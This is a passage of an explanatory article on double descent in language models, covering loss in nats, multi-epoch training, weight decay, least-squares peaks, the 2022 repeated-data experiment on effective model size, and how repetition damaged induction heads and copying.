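# Double descent in language models: repeated training data, superposition and in-context learning

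## Double descent and how language models are trained

Double descent is a pattern in a machine-learning model's errors on data outside its training set. As the model gets larger, gets more data or trains for longer, these errors fall, rise to a peak, and then fall again. The peak sits near the point where the model can just fit its training data exactly. Classical statistics predicts only the first fall and the rise, because a model with too few parameters misses real patterns and one with too many fits random noise in its sample. On that view, the best model lies somewhere in between. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the effect in 2018, though Manfred Opper had described similar behaviour in 1995. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers and from models simple enough to solve on paper. Large language models differ from these in what they predict and in how often they train on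 each piece of data.

### What a language model minimises

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are the whole words or fragments of words into which software splits the text. They average four to five characters in the English texts analysed in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025). The network's output depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and current models have billions of them. At each training step, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually came next, and the loss for that token is −log p. An optimiser then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

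Loss calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it probability 1/2, 4.6 nats if it gave it 1/100, and zero if it gave it 1. Training loss is the average over the training text, and test loss is the average over held-out text, which the model never trains on. Many papers call test loss validation or evaluation loss.

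Test loss cannot reach zero because text is not perfectly predictable. In the mid-twentieth century, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English passages to estimate how uncertain each letter is given the ones before it. Scheibner and colleagues point out that training a language model amounts to the same task. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), a model's average loss was 2.56 nats per token, about the uncertainty of a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. At three or four characters per token, this is close to Shannon's figure of one bit per character.

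Such a figure is only an upper bound on the true unpredictability of text, since a better model might achieve a lower one. It is unclear how far the bound could still drop. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web text the loss kept falling slowly as they gave models more preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a floor. Some tokens late in a long passage became almost certain, but the average loss stayed above zero for every model they tried.

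This changes what it means to fit the data exactly. An image classifier fits a photograph of a cat exactly when it outputs "cat", and a good classifier can do that for a photograph it has never seen. But suppose a memo in the training data says "the meeting will take place on Thursday". Several weekdays could follow "on", and grammar and general knowledge can't determine which one does. A model that gives "Thursday" a probability near 1 must have stored something about that particular memo. At 2.56 nats per token, a document of 1,000 tokens contains roughly 3,700 bits that the model cannot work out from context and would have to store in its parameters. Near-zero training loss on text therefore requires memorisation, and a model can memorise only a limited number of bits per parameter.

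### One pass or many

An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Researchers often train image classifiers for hundreds of epochs. Developers have mostly trained language models for about one, because they didn't have enough compute to run all their text through a large model.

The open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) come close to the pure case. Their main training corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens. The model with 7 billion parameters went through it once, and the model with 32 billion stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, a little short of a single pass. (A later and much smaller stage of training did draw on the best of the same data.)

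It is no longer safe to assume that a language model was trained in a single pass over its data. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) introduces the Loopie models, whose first training stage made four passes over about 570 billion unique tokens, for 2.28 trillion tokens in total. Their developers had found that repeated training on good text worked better than a single pass over a larger corpus of lower average quality. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model with 31.6 billion parameters whose developers set the number of epochs separately for each source, with several for the best material and one or none for the rest. A single run, in this case of about 27 trillion tokens, can therefore include both one-pass and multi-epoch training, so a model may not have a single epoch count.

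Whether a model sees its training data once or repeatedly matters for overfitting, in which a model fits its training data at the expense of its performance on new data. In a strict one-pass run, every batch of text is new to the model, so the training loss is close to a test loss. On a second pass, the training loss can fall below the test loss.

It also matters for weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step. In its simplest form, a parameter w becomes

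(1 − ηλ)·w − η·(gradient of the loss),

where η is the learning rate, or step size, and λ sets the strength of the decay. Weight decay is a standard form of regularisation, the general name for measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. That description suits multi-epoch training better than one-pass training. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, found no regularising effect at all in language models that see their data once; the decay acted like a change in the step size, which lowered the training loss. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), models with a billion parameters gained nothing from weight decay over one epoch of 96 billion tokens, and converged faster without it.

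*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments that swept weight decay for models of 30 million and 370 million parameters. The best weight decay rose with the number of epochs, reaching 1.6 for the smaller model. This suggests that repeated text creates a risk of overfitting that fresh text does not. D'Angelo and colleagues studied how weight decay helps by training an image classifier for a fixed number of steps on sets of 10,000 to 5 million images. On the small sets, weight decay lowered test error but did not stop the network from reaching zero training error. They argue that even then, weight decay works by changing the course of training rather than by limiting what the network can store.

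### The interpolation threshold and three ways to cross it

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model can just fit its training data exactly. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, define it as the model complexity at which the training error reaches zero. For a neural network, the number of parameters alone does not determine the threshold, since a large network that stops training early may fit less than a smaller one that trains to the end. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore defined the threshold for the whole training procedure. A procedure's "effective model complexity" is the largest number of samples on which it gets the training error to about zero, and the threshold is where that number equals the size of the training set.

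They hypothesize that anything that increases effective complexity lowers the test error when the model is well below or well above the threshold, but can raise or lower it near the threshold. They acknowledge that they had no principled way to choose how small the training error must be to count as zero (they used 0.1), and that they could not predict how wide the region around the threshold would be.

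The best-known form is model-wise double descent, in which the model grows while the data stay fixed. Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 15% of the pictures a wrong label. Test error peaked at about the width where the network could just fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, and then fell for wider networks. They also saw a peak as they increased the size of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These were small translation models, trained to completion on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs with no false labels added.

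Sample-wise double descent appears when the dataset grows and the model stays fixed. Fitting more data takes a larger model, so adding data moves the threshold towards larger models, and a model that was beyond the peak can end up at it. Some of the translation transformers did worse on held-out text after training on 18,000 samples than after training on 4,000. More often, performance reached a plateau over which a good deal of extra data brought no improvement.

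Epoch-wise double descent occurs over training time, with the model and data fixed. The test error of a large network falls, rises as the training error approaches zero, and then falls again. A medium-sized network that barely reaches zero training error shows the classical U-shape, so stopping early would have given a lower test error. The test error of a network too small to fit the data keeps falling. There is less evidence from language for this form of double descent. The epoch-wise peaks of Nakkiran and colleagues came from image classifiers trained on data with false labels, and their translation transformers showed a peak over model size but none over training time.

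In all of these experiments, the peaks are clearest when the data is noisy and training continues until the fit is nearly exact. OpenAI's short account of the work describes the peak without added label noise as "smaller and easy to miss". Nakkiran and colleagues regard false labels as a stand-in for anything in the data that the model family cannot capture. Ordinary text arguably contains such noise already, because context does not fully determine which words appear. Most of the peaks disappeared with early stopping, which means halting training when held-out error is lowest, but one image-classification setting still had a peak as model size increased.

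### A peak in numbers

Least squares, the standard way of fitting a straight-line relationship, is simple enough for the whole curve to be worked out. Each sample has d input values and one output, and the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The learner has to recover the d weights from n samples by minimising the squared error on them, without regularisation. Let t = n/d be the number of samples per parameter, let r be the variance of the noise, and let the signal have variance 1. When d is large, the expected squared error on a new sample is

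1 − t + r/(1 − t) for t below 1, and

r·t/(t − 1) for t above 1.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) analyses this kind of problem in detail, and *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in this form. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) compares an equivalent version with simulations at 1,000 parameters and finds close agreement. The table below gives the values for r = 0.25, with those for a regularised fit in the last column.

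| Samples per parameter, t | Error, no regularisation | Error, best-tuned regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.68 |
| 1.1 | 2.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

With no data, the unregularised error is 1.25, the signal plus the noise. It falls to 1.0 at t = 0.5, its lowest point before the peak. Collecting 80% more data from there multiplies the error by 2.6. The formula goes to infinity at t = 1, and the error doesn't return to 1.0 until about t = 1.33. After that, more data always helps, and the error approaches 0.25, the noise that no method can remove.

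The peak occurs because at t = 1 only one set of weights fits all the samples, and fitting their noise takes very large weights. With fewer samples, many sets of weights fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. With more samples, no exact fit exists and the noise averages out. Rocks and Mehta trace the large weights to directions in the input data along which the training samples hardly vary. The model infers a steep slope along these directions from almost no evidence, then extrapolates it to new inputs.

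Regularisation can lower or remove the peak. The last column of the table comes from ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights and is the least-squares counterpart of weight decay. At the best penalty strength, which Hastie and colleagues derive, the peak disappears and the error falls steadily down the column. Weaker penalties reduce the peak but don't remove it.

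It is less certain that deep networks peak for the same reason. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, still describe the effect as poorly understood in modern deep learning. Their experiments suggest a related cause, since much of the extra loss at the peak seems to come from relying on one particular fit. When they trained networks on purely random labels, the loss of an ordinary network at the peak was about four times that of an average over many sampled networks. The average stayed near 2.3 nats, the loss from giving ten classes equal probability.

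For language models, the more pressing question is whether they ever train near the interpolation threshold, and whether their test loss peaks when they do. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, and suggest that regularisation and early stopping may be the reason. Those studies mostly trained models on text they saw about once. Developers now repeat data on purpose, and a model can memorise a small repeated portion while the rest of its training text stays new.

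## Repeating a tenth of the training tokens: the 2022 experiment

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested this mixed case in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. Developers repeat some training text on purpose and some by accident, when deduplication software misses copies in web data. The team wanted to know how much a small repeated portion could harm a model when the rest of its training text was new.

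### How the experiment worked

Each model in the main experiment trained on 100 billion tokens. In the standard setting, 90 billion of these came from text shown once, and the other 10 billion came from a repeated pool, a small random sample of text that the model saw many times. Both parts came from one dataset of 400 billion tokens, which was large enough that the new text never ran out. More than half of the dataset was filtered web pages, and about a third was books. The researchers compared models by their loss on a held-out test set that contained nothing from the pool.

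In this design, the repeat count determines the size of the repeated pool, because the two must multiply to 10 billion tokens. The pool can be 1 billion tokens shown 10 times, for example, or 10 million tokens shown 1,000 times. Raising the repeat count therefore concentrates the same amount of repeated training on less text.

Hernandez and colleagues varied model size over three orders of magnitude, up to about a billion parameters, and pool size over two and a half orders of magnitude. They also varied the share of training tokens that came from the pool (the repeated-token fraction) from 1% to 90%. They left the 1% results out of their fits because those results were too noisy.

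The researchers expressed the damage as a loss of effective model size. They first trained control models of many sizes on text without repetition. The test loss of these models followed a power law in model size, which is a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. A damaged model's effective size is the size at which this line gives the same loss.

### The worst repeat count is in the middle

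For a model with 800 million parameters, the damage was greatest when the repeated pool was about 0.1% of the training tokens and appeared about 100 times. The model's test loss rose nearly to that of a control model with 340 million parameters, so repetition cut its effective size by about half. Hernandez and colleagues note that leaving out that tenth of the training would have done much less harm. Repeating a larger pool a few times, or a tiny pool very many times, did little damage.

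The damage grew steeply with the repeated-token fraction. At 3%, the worst repeat count reduced effective model size by a factor of at most 1.15. At 50%, the effective size of the 800-million-parameter model fell by a factor of 10. The largest reported reduction, at 90%, was a factor of 73. Test loss understates some of the harm, because repetition damaged the models' ability to copy text from earlier in the prompt more than it damaged their average prediction.

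The worst repeat count depended on the size of the model. When 10% of the training tokens came from data repeated 122 times, models up to about 100 million parameters stayed close to the power law. Larger models did worse than it predicted, with the damage centred at around a billion parameters. With 1,220 repeats, the damage appeared in smaller models. Models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times its size.

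This matters when developers use small models to predict how large ones will behave. A developer who tested 122 repeats only on models below 100 million parameters would have found almost no harm, and a straight line drawn through those results would have been wrong for a model ten times larger.

### Learning curves and training loss on the pool

To see how models reached their final loss, Hernandez and colleagues tracked the test loss of 800-million-parameter models throughout training, with repeated tokens making up 90% or 50% of the training data. At 90%, with between about 100 and 10,000 repeats, test loss fell, rose in the middle of training, and then fell again, which is a literal double descent. At 50%, test loss didn't rise, but in the worst-affected models it barely improved for a long stretch of training.

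They also measured the training loss on the repeated pool and found that the peaks and plateaus occurred as this loss approached zero. When they compared models of different sizes at about 120 repeats, test loss likewise departed from the power law at the sizes where models began to fit the pool far better than other text. In one respect this matches the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues on image classifiers, where test error peaked as training error reached zero.

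Hernandez and colleagues suggest using this as a diagnostic. A developer can track the loss on repeated documents separately and treat a fall towards zero as a sign that repetition is probably harming the model. The diagnostic can't measure how great the harm is, though, because a tiny pool shown 10,000 times will also have a training loss near zero but do little damage. To judge the harm, the developer would also need to know the size of the pool, or compare the model with a run without repetition.

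The team repeated the experiment on computer code, training for 2.2 passes over about 45 billion tokens of Python. Double descent appeared again, and the damage still fell within a range of repeat counts that depended on model size. The range was noisier than for ordinary text and had a different shape. This may be partly because the fit combined two repeated-token fractions, compared with five for ordinary text. The supposedly unrepeated part of the Python data was also shown about twice, and programmers copy a lot of code from one another.

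Further training on new Python code undid some of the harm to a model trained at the worst repeat count, with 90% of its training tokens repeated. The model soon forgot the repeated pool, and the 73-fold loss of effective size shrank to a 1.6-fold loss compared with training on Python from scratch. It still did worse than a model first trained on unrepeated text, and needed several billion tokens of Python to catch up.

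### The damage band

To predict where repetition does the most harm, Hernandez and colleagues fitted a band of harmful repeat counts for each model size. Within the band, the damage is at least half its maximum on a logarithmic scale. Each edge follows a power law,

E = k · N^a,

where E is the repeat count and N is the number of parameters. The left edge, where the damage sets in, has k = 4.2 million and a = −0.56. The right edge, where it fades, has k = 51 million and a = −0.50. Because both exponents are negative, larger models suffer at lower repeat counts.

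For a model with 800 million parameters, N^−0.56 is about 1/97,000, which puts the left edge at 43 repeats, and N^−0.50 is about 1/28,000, which puts the right edge at about 1,800. The table gives the band for other model sizes and the number of training tokens per parameter in a run of 100 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Left edge (repeats) | Right edge (repeats) | Training tokens per parameter |
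|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 505 | 16,100 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 139 | 5,100 | 1,000 |
| 800 million | 43 | 1,800 | 125 |
| 175 billion | 2.1 | 122 | 0.6 |

The last row is for a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. It implies that showing such a model part of the data just twice could noticeably damage it. Hernandez and colleagues drew the same conclusion and warned developers of large models to be careful about repeating sources like Wikipedia and books. But the largest models they trained had about a billion parameters, so the prediction extrapolates the fit to a model more than 100 times larger.

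Hernandez and colleagues cautioned that the band holds for a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens. They had trained their models before the Chinchilla study of 2022, which found that compute is best spent at about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that standard, 100 billion tokens suits a model of 5 billion parameters. The 800-million-parameter model received about six times its compute-optimal amount, and a 175-billion-parameter model would have received about 3% of its own. They expected the harm to large models to be milder in practice, because developers train them for longer and the learning curves improve again after the peak. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues reran the experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), with token budgets that grow with the model.

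The two formulas also give the edges more precisely than the data support. Each damage curve had only about six points, so its true peak could lie between two of them. The individual curves were noisy, and a clean trend appeared only when the team averaged them across fractions from 3% to 90%. This averaging combines pools of very different sizes. At 43 repeats, the pool holds about 70 million tokens if the fraction is 3%, and about 2.1 billion if it is 90%. We therefore can't tell from the fit whether the repeat count matters in itself or mostly because it determines the size of the pool.

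Evidence from a larger model, published within months, gives a reason to doubt the extrapolation. *Galactica* (2022) describes a family of language models for science, with up to 120 billion parameters, trained on 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 passes over their corpus. For the largest model, the formulas above give a damage band of roughly 3 to 150 repeats, so four passes would fall just inside it. Yet validation loss kept falling through four epochs for every model size, which the developers called unexpected in light of the 2022 results. The two cases differ because *Galactica*'s developers repeated the whole corpus and used a larger token budget. At the least, repeat count and parameter count are not enough to predict harm under other conditions.

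Hernandez and colleagues list further limits. They repeated a random sample of text, whereas developers usually choose good text to repeat. They measured loss, not performance on practical tasks. They didn't test early stopping, weight decay or other regularisation, and they say the edges could move a good deal with different regularisation. The lack of these tests is a serious gap, since regularisation can remove the peak altogether in least squares.

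### Why would a small pool do so much harm?

Hernandez and colleagues offer an informal explanation based on the model's "incentives" to memorise or generalise. Training lowers the average loss over all training tokens, including those from the pool, so memorising the pool could lower the average even if it made the model worse at predicting everything else.

They illustrate this with rough numbers. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one with 400 million has a loss of about 2.2. Perfectly memorised text has a loss of 0. If the larger model memorises the pool and becomes as bad as the smaller one on the remaining 90% of tokens, its average training loss is

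0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98 nats.

This is slightly below 2.0, so the exchange lowers the training loss, although the model is now worse on every text outside the pool.

The sum doesn't explain why the damage peaks, so they also consider capacity, the amount of information about its training data that a model can store. The model can't memorise a large pool that it sees only a few times, and memorising a tiny pool takes up little capacity. They suspect that the damage peaks in between, where the model can memorise the pool but needs a large part of its capacity to do so.

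The paper's example of the harmless extreme is 0.01% of the data shown 1,000 times. That doesn't fit its own results for the model under discussion, where 1,000 repeats is well inside the harmful range of 43 to 1,800. A pool of 0.001% shown 10,000 times would be a safer example.

If a fraction f of the training tokens is repeated, memorising the pool lowers the average training loss as long as the loss on the other tokens stays below 2.0/(1 − f). The table compares this threshold with a rough estimate of the loss at the worst repeat count for other values of f. The estimate starts from 2.0 nats and assumes, as in the example, that halving the effective size raises the loss by a tenth.

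| Repeated-token fraction | Break-even loss (nats) | Reduction in effective size | Estimated loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.06 | 1.15 times | 2.04 |
| 10% | 2.22 | 2 to 2.35 times | 2.20 to 2.25 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 10 times | 2.7 |
| 90% | 20 | 73 times | 3.6 |

At 3%, the estimated loss is just below break-even. At 10%, it could fall on either side. With an effective size of 340 million parameters instead of 400 million, the sum is slightly more than 2.0 and the exchange no longer gives a net benefit, but the estimates are too rough to settle such a close case. At 50% and 90%, the actual damage is far below the limit implied by the incentive argument. The argument thus gives an approximate upper limit on the damage but does not predict how much occurs.

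It also doesn't explain why memorising the pool should do as much harm as halving the model's size. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style transformers at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 2.9 billion bits for 800 million parameters. At 2.0 nats, the model would have to store about 2.9 bits per token. The pool that harmed this model most had about 100 million tokens, so storing all of it would take about 290 million bits, or a tenth of the capacity. At the right edge of the band, the pool has only about 5.6 million tokens and would take up less than 1%.

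If a model lost a tenth of its capacity and used the rest as well as before, its loss on new text would rise only to about 2.03 nats. Its average training loss would then be 1.83, much better than the 1.98 in the example. So either the 2022 models stored the pool very inefficiently, or memorising it did harm in some way other than using up capacity. The capacity estimate may also not fit this case well, because Morris and colleagues measured it on random sequences after training to saturation. A model that has seen a text 100 times alongside a stream of new text may need far more parameters per stored bit. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how much of the network went to memorisation and left that to future work.

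Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) make the incentive idea more precise in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They treat a fully trained model as one that allocates its limited capacity wherever the next unit lowers the loss most. Under this assumption, the model stores a fact only if it makes up a large enough share of the training data. Otherwise, using the same capacity for general patterns in web text lowers the loss more.

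They tested this by mixing invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the mixture or less, and its recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. Much longer training made little difference. At 20%, recall was still near zero after the model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times, in varied wording. This supports the view that different kinds of data compete for capacity. It also shows that thousands of repeats don't guarantee memorisation if the repeated set is large for the model.

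The theory does not easily explain the slope of the damage band. Gu and colleagues predict that the frequency at which a fact becomes worth storing scales as model size to the power of about −1.28, and they measured an exponent of −1.15. The left edge of the 2022 band falls less steeply, with an exponent of −0.56. The slopes might be expected to be similar, because a document's frequency is proportional to its repeat count when the number of training tokens is fixed. The comparison is loose, because the edge marks where harm appears, not where memorisation begins. Still, an account based only on the best use of capacity would have to explain the difference.

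### Is a peak over repeat count double descent?

Hernandez and colleagues call their result double descent and say it shows that the effect can arise in one part of a model's training data. The framework of Nakkiran and colleagues gives good reason to accept this. A higher repeat count raises the effective model complexity, because the model makes more passes over the pool, and lowers the number of samples to fit, because the pool is smaller. Both changes move the model across the interpolation threshold for the pool, from being unable to fit it to fitting it easily.

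But the model never comes close to fitting its whole training set. When repeated data makes up 10% of the training tokens, the model's average training loss would be at least 1.8 nats even if it fully memorised the repeated pool. The threshold applies only to that pool, while the test loss depends on what the model learned from the rest of the data.

The curve over repeat count also has a different shape, with no first fall. Loss starts low with no repetition, rises to a peak and then falls back towards its starting value. There is no first fall because the curve starts with a model that already performs well, having trained on new text, rather than the overly simple model of the classical picture. In ordinary double descent, the second fall can take loss below its first minimum, but here it can at best return loss to its starting value.

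At a 10% repeated fraction, the curve of test loss against model size looks more like a bend than a peak. With 122 repeats, a model with 100 million parameters kept nearly all its effective size, while one with 800 million performed like a model of 340 to 400 million. The larger model still did better than the smaller one, whereas some larger transformers in the translation experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues had a higher test loss than smaller ones.

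The learning curves at 90% come closest to standard double descent, since test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. But a tenth of each model's training tokens were new, and this fresh text could have contributed to the final fall. Nakkiran and colleagues trained on a fixed set of images, so their second descent could not have come from new examples. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a closer counterpart in language, where models trained only on the same 100 million tokens had a higher loss at 200 epochs and a lower one again after more epochs.

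## What repetition did inside the 2022 models

Test loss measures how much repetition worsened a model's overall performance, but not which abilities it affected. Hernandez and colleagues therefore tested their models on copying, meaning predicting text that has already appeared in the prompt. They treat copying as a form of generalisation because the same procedure works for any text, while memorising a document helps only with that document. Copying is also one of the few abilities whose mechanism researchers can describe in fair detail.

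### How a transformer copies a name

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer usually contains several attention heads and a block called an MLP. For every token, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings information from the highly weighted ones to the current position. The MLP then processes each position separately.

Suppose a passage mentions "the Potters", which the software splits into the tokens "Pot" and "ters". When "Pot" appears again, "ters" is a good prediction. A one-layer model can make this prediction using a skip-trigram, a learned association between an earlier token, the current token and the next one. With "Pot" as the current token, an attention head gives a high weight to the earlier "ters", which raises the probability that "ters" comes next. The head can't detect whether the earlier "ters" came directly after "Pot". It relies on an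 association between these particular tokens, so it helps little with unfamiliar names.

An induction head follows a more general rule, which takes two layers:

1. At the earlier "ters", a head in the first layer adds the information that the previous token was "Pot".
2. When "Pot" appears again, the induction head in the second layer gives a high weight to any position that carries this information, and so finds "ters".
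3. The induction head raises the probability of "ters".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by what they do on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, which is called prefix matching, and makes that token more likely. The definition uses random tokens because induction heads work even on tokens that never occurred together in training. The paper argues that these heads also play a major role in in-context learning, the ability to solve a new task from examples in the prompt.

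### Eleven copies of a paragraph

Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. They converted this loss into an effective model size by comparing it with the copying loss of control models. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated, the worst repeat count reduced effective size by a factor of 3 on this test for several models, but by at most 1.15 on ordinary test loss. Repetition harmed copying more than test loss at every fraction of repeated tokens, especially between 3% and 20%.

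They also measured the loss on each successive copy of a paragraph, using two-layer models with 50% of their training tokens repeated. For most of these models, the loss fell as the number of copies grew. At the worst repeat count, the loss was much higher and further copies didn't reduce it. The result was about the same when they cut the paragraph from 1,463 characters to 125, so prompt length was not the problem. These models also gained less than usual from earlier context in ordinary test text, though the harm was milder.

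The factors of 3 and 1.15 are hard to compare, because effective size depends on how quickly a measure improves as models grow. If copying improves slowly with size, a small rise in copying loss will look like a large drop in effective size. The flat loss across copies is more convincing because it doesn't depend on converting loss to effective size, although it comes from very small models with far more repetition.

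Prefix matching measures the heads more directly. The test uses random tokens, so a model can't do well by remembering its training text. For the 3% case, the paper reports a 32% reduction in effective model size, a factor of 1.47, and a factor of 2. The first two are the same result, since 1/1.47 is 0.68, and both are averages over model sizes. The factor of 2 appears in the main text without any mention of an average or a particular model, so 1.47 is safer to cite.

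Repetition damaged prefix matching less consistently than it damaged copying. It hurt prefix matching more than test loss when the fraction of repeated tokens was low, but not across the whole range. In one extreme case, with 50% repeated tokens, a 1.5-million-parameter model's ability to copy paragraphs broke down completely. The model had the test loss expected of a 30,000-parameter model and the prefix-matching score expected of a 2,000-parameter one, though those sizes are presumably extrapolated from much larger control models.

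### Models small enough to inspect

Hernandez and colleagues also trained models with one or two layers and no MLPs, whose workings are easier to trace. They compared the probabilities that control and damaged models gave to the correct token in the *Harry Potter* paragraph. Repeated data made up 10% of the one-layer damaged model's training tokens.

| Correct continuation | Layers | Control model | Damaged model |
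|---|---|---|---|
| "ters" after "Pot", last three appearances | 1 | over 97% | under 4% |
| "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 2 | 92% | 10% |
| "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 2 | 44% | 4.9% |
| "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 2 | 68% | 0.4% |

The last row is an example of fuzzy copying, where a familiar name returns in an altered form. The control model's odds on the correct token were about 500 times higher than the damaged model's. These rows are the most dramatic cases. The two-layer damaged model did slightly better than the control on some repeated names, and the overall difference was less obvious than with one layer.

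The team then tried to trace the failure to particular heads. In a model without MLPs, each head adds directly to the scores from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities, so researchers can read off each head's contribution. The team wanted to know whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it. Both seemed to happen weakly, but the team found no clear evidence for either. They nevertheless suggest in their discussion that a skip-trigram head may have entirely replaced the induction head in one two-layer model, though the attribution analysis doesn't establish this.

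One-layer models also showed double descent on repeated data, even though they can't form the two-layer induction-head circuit described above. Damage to induction heads may add to the harm in larger models, but it isn't necessary for a peak. Chudnovsky and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from linear regression with duplicated samples, where test error peaks in a model that has no attention heads.

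### Python and further training

If repetition mainly damages general procedures such as copying, it should do extra harm on text unlike the training data. Hernandez and colleagues tested their language models on Python code and found a small, noisy effect. The average model-size multiplier was 0.84 when 50% of tokens were repeated and 0.75 when 90% were. These figures appear to measure only the harm beyond that on ordinary text, where the same fractions reduced effective model size far more. The extra harm on Python was greater at 90%, whereas the disproportionate damage to induction heads was clearest at low fractions, so one form of damage may not account for both results.

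After fine-tuning, or further training on new data, a damaged model had only a 1.6-fold loss of effective size on Python. The paper is inconsistent about how damaged the model was before fine-tuning. Its discussion gives a 73-fold loss with 90% of tokens repeated, but its results section gives a 10-fold loss with 50% repeated. The 73-fold loss is more likely because the caption of the relevant figure also gives 90%. Most of the loss disappeared in either case, but the comparison is loose because the starting loss is for ordinary text and the final one is for Python.

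After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on repeated text still did worse than one trained from scratch. Some of this deficit may come from the fine-tuning setup, which used half the normal learning rate. But a model pretrained on unrepeated text did better under the same setup, so repetition must have left some lasting disadvantage. If the repeated pool had done harm only by occupying parameters, forgetting it during fine-tuning should have freed them and removed the deficit. The team did not report whether the model's ability to copy recovered.

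### Did memorisation displace the induction heads?

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorised text and induction heads compete for a model's capacity. Their evidence is that copying, prefix matching and test loss all get worse when the model memorises the repeated data, but they did not observe the competition itself.

A simpler possibility is that memorisation removes the need to learn copying. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied this in a small transformer. Each prompt contained labelled items followed by one whose label the model had to predict. The model could memorise the label during training or copy it from the prompt. It memorised when there were far fewer than about 10,000 distinct items and learned to copy when there were far more.

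Nguyen and Reddy found that the outcome depended on how fast the network learned to memorise relative to copying, not on limited capacity. The memorising and copying parts of the network were largely independent, but once the model had memorised the labels, little error remained to push it to learn copying. Nguyen and Reddy add that capacity could be the limiting factor in other architectures.

This explanation fits the 2022 results poorly when the repeated fraction is low. When 3% of the tokens are repeated, memorising them removes at most 3% of the training signal for copying, which seems far too little to cause a threefold loss of effective size. The repeated text was probably not unusually poor material for learning to copy either. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that the formation of induction heads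 depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens recur. The repeated text was a random sample of the main dataset, so on average it should have contained about as many recurring pairs as the rest.

Repetition can even help induction heads form. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to look up a value in a list of pairs, a task that an induction head can solve. Repeating the relevant pair within a prompt made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and using two of the queries unusually often across the training set made it appear up to twice as soon. With too much repetition, the models learned strategies that failed on unrepeated test data. The experiment shows that the effect on copying depends on the kind and amount of repetition, although it did not repeat whole documents.

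Hernandez and colleagues reported prefix-matching scores without disabling any heads, so the link from a low score to poor copying also needs a causal test. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short copied sequences to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This raised the activity of induction heads without consistently improving in-context learning. They then disabled the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. In-context learning suffered more than when they disabled random heads, and the largest relative drop was in models trained only on natural text. Induction heads therefore matter, but their scores don't measure how much a model relies on them.

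### Where language models keep memorised text

The idea that memorised text and general abilities compete for a model's parameters would be more plausible if both depended on the same weights. Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether they do.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found considerable separation in OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their method uses curvature, or how sharply the loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. Directions used for many texts have high average curvature, while those used for one memorised passage are nearly flat on average. Removing the flatter directions from the MLPs in three layers reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model could reproduce exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%.

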